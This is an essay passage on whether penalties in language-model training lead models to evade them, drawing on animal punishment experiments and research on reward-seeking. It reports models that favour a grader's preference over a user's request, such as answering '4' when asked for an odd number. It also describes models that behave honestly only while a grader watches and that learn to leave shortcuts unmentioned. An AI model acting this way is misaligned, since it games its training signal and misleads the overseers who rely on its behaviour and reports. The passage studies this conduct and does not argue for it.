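A hungry pigeon wants the grain, but a model may not want its score in the same way. In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations need not have been about the reward.

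In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a can. The AI is processing information about trash and cans while it works, so training strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. It may later learn that the button exists, but if it has never acted to get the button pressed, training has not strengthened any tendency to seize the button. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

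The distinction affects which escapes a penalty can lead to. If Turner is right about a model, it drifts toward whichever of its existing outputs scores higher rather than looking for ways around the penalty, so it can't learn an escape that it never samples. A model that seeks reward could infer from a description of the scoring rule that a certain behavior would escape the penalty, and then try it for the first time. On Turner's view, a penalty is therefore less likely to lead to new behavior, but no less likely to shift the model to an escape it already samples.

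Others disagree about how far the argument extends. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and leads directly to high-scoring behavior, whereas a model with an unrelated goal would first have to work out that scoring well serves that goal.

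Turner revised part of his argument in 2025. He had assumed that an AI would know nothing about rewards early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about them. But language models have already read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself turn a model into a reward optimizer. He also points out that most of what people call reward hacking, such as hardcoding the answers to tests, is an unintended way of doing the task and doesn't show that the model cares about the score.

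In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of this by training two copies of a model on different invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of Python code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used the style showed how far the model followed the grader's preference over the other authority's.

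Putting the information in a prompt would have been simpler, but models can treat information in a prompt as unreliable. Using two opposing authorities also matters, because a model that had learned only that graders like a style might use that style because it inferred that users liked it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to models from several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The models sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning went on, while their preferences among the other authorities changed much less. In one evaluation, the prompt asked a late version of the model for a random odd number but also contained stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

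To check the method, they also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. One, based on gpt-oss-120b, showed an average difference of 86 percentage points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

These results are good evidence that training can make a model's behavior depend on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't refute Turner's narrower claim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The model that answered 4 put the grader's reward ahead of the user's request, but one answer doesn't show the reliable preference that Turner's definition requires. For predicting the shift, though, it matters more that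 the model's behavior depends on these beliefs than why it does. A model that acts on what it thinks the grader rewards can look for a way to avoid the penalty, so it is closer to the searching AI in Yudkowsky's argument than the pigeon is.

### Recognizing when the penalty applies

Animals also learn when a penalty applies, but Brethower and Reynolds's pigeons had to get shocks during one stimulus and not the other to learn this. A language model can infer from a description when the penalty applies.

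Højmark and colleagues showed this in tests of models' honesty. They trained copies of a model on documents about tasks that an agent could finish only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version of the documents, graders rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. They then tested the model by having it promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it later found it needed. Which version the model had been trained on made little difference to its honesty if it came from early in the training run, but a large difference if it came from late in the run. A second test, about falsifying records, gave the same result.

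A penalty for dishonesty could therefore work by changing what such a model believes about the grader. The model would be honest wherever it expected a grader to reward honesty, but its behavior elsewhere might not change. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change only these beliefs, and that while a grader is watching, the resulting model can look identical to one that wants to be honest.

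A model can move the penalized behavior to situations it judges to be ungraded, including some it has never met in training, so a shift is more likely in models than in animals. How often current models consider the grader is less clear. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, though this awareness did not necessarily change what the model did. Anthropic notes that an audit is informative only if the model behaves as it would outside the audit.

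### What happens when the penalty ends

Punished responses often come back when the shocks stop. In Dunham's two rats, pressing and drinking both rose above their earlier levels, and he described this overshoot as typical of punished responses. In *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, the researchers shocked rats on a third of trials for four days, then gave them at least four sessions to return to their usual rate of responding before the next test.

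How fully a punished response recovers depends on the strength of the punishment. Solomon describes a range of shocks from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest only arouse the animal or serve as a signal, stronger ones suppress the response temporarily, even stronger ones suppress it partly but permanently, and the strongest stop it permanently. Even mild punishment can have a lasting effect if the animal has a rewarded alternative. Solomon cites an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer (1943), who punished animals for taking a familiar route to food and then opened a new one. The animals never used the old route again.

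An animal's punished behavior can also recover while the punishment continues. Rachlin (1966), in *Recovery of responses during mild punishment*, gave pigeons mild shocks for pecking during one of two alternating periods. The birds eventually pecked as fast in the punished period as in the other. When the food stopped but the shocks continued, pecking died out faster in the punished period, so the shocks still affected the birds.

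Researchers disagree about why punished responses return after punishment ends. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) revisits a 1944 experiment by Estes in which the food had stopped. Adding shocks made the animals stop responding sooner, but responding increased when the shocks ended. This result contributed to the view that punishment suppresses behavior only indirectly and temporarily. Azrin and Holz suggested in 1966 that the shock might have signaled that no food was coming, so the animals had reason to try again when the shocks ended.

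A model never perceives its penalty, so the end of the penalty can't act as such a signal. Its weights also stay fixed until someone trains it again, so time alone doesn't bring a suppressed behavior back. A different prompt can still bring it back, as the word "quarantine" did in the experiments on inoculation, and so can further training if the behavior still earns a reward.

How quickly a penalized shortcut returns depends on the kind of training. Suppose a penalty has made the shortcut rare and a developer then removes the penalty. The shortcut scores 1 and the only alternative, an honest attempt, scores 0.5. The table shows roughly how many of the earlier logit updates, with a step size of 0.1, it takes for the shortcut to reach a probability of 50 percent.

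| Probability when the penalty ends | Training on the model's own samples | Training on supplied examples of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 updates | 15 updates |
| 1% | 1,100 updates | 28 updates |
| 0.1% | 10,000 updates | 40 updates |

When the model learns from its own samples, a shortcut that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to return, because the model seldom produces it and so there is little to reinforce. Training the model on supplied examples of the shortcut avoids this delay. A strong penalty therefore protects well against the shortcut returning by accident during reinforcement learning, but poorly against someone who deliberately fine-tunes the model on it.

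Real networks share weights between outputs, so the numbers will differ, but earlier experiments fit the pattern for a model's own samples. After Turpin and colleagues trained a model to ignore misleading hints, it rarely followed them, but it did so again once that earned a reward. Feng and colleagues could not use rewards to restore admissions of failure that had effectively disappeared from a model's samples.

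In a model, the replacement behavior may also persist after the penalty ends. Dunham's pigeons pecked the wall less once the shocks stopped, since pecking the wall had never earned grain. By contrast, a shortcut that the model doesn't mention still earns its full score. Without the penalty, mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts score the same, so the average update favors whichever is more common. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned 63.6 percent of its shortcuts, so removing the penalty would have favored mentioning them. If the run had continued until the model left most shortcuts unmentioned, removing the penalty could have reinforced leaving them unmentioned. A developer who discovers such a penalty late may have to return to an earlier version of the model or directly reward it for mentioning shortcuts.

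### More trials, and copies of the learner

Models usually get far more trials than animals. One pass through the training problems that Zhu and colleagues used, with eight attempts at each, gives a model 60,000 attempts. A model that takes some evasion once in 10,000 attempts has a 99.8 percent chance of doing so at least once in that pass. An animal that evaded at the same rate but had only 500 chances to respond would have about a 5 percent chance. Imada and colleagues' rat received more than 10,000 shocks before it began to jump in a way that shortened them, and a large training run can give a model that many attempts.

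Models go through more trials than animals, so training is more likely to find and strengthen rare escapes, but also rare honest solutions. Which becomes more common still depends on the scores. Animals can learn from far fewer penalties. In Dunham's rats, the punished response dropped immediately, whereas a typical gradient update changes a model's probabilities only slightly.

Solomon reports that animals also adapt to punishment after long exposure, so a new, intense punisher works better than a familiar one, and a shock that grows slowly tends to work less well than one that is strong from the start. For a model, however, the thousandth score of −1 has the same effect as the first if the model's probabilities and the rest of the update are the same.

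Developers can also copy a model, but researchers cannot copy an animal. Munavi could shock each gerbil for only one activity and had to compare it with other animals. Dunham switched the punishments for his two rats, but their behavior had already changed, so the second phase started from a different point. Belrose and Pope note that researchers can reset an AI after each experiment and repeat the experiment exactly, without the AI adapting to earlier runs. Højmark and colleagues relied on this when they gave opposite beliefs to two copies of one model.

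Copying a model doesn't change which behaviors a penalty makes more likely, but it lets a developer try the penalty on a copy and discard that copy if it shifts to an evasion. This should make unwanted shifts less common in released models, but only for evasions the developer can detect. Samin doubts that researchers could convince a sufficiently capable AI that a simulated environment was real, so tests on copies might never show what it would do outside the tests. Byrnes adds that resetting is less useful for an AI that keeps learning as it works, because the version in use soon differs from the one researchers tested.

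When Feng and colleagues restarted training from the same half-trained model, random sampling alone led to very different rates of admitting failure across runs. Even with current models, a developer may therefore need to try a penalty on several copies to learn its usual effect.
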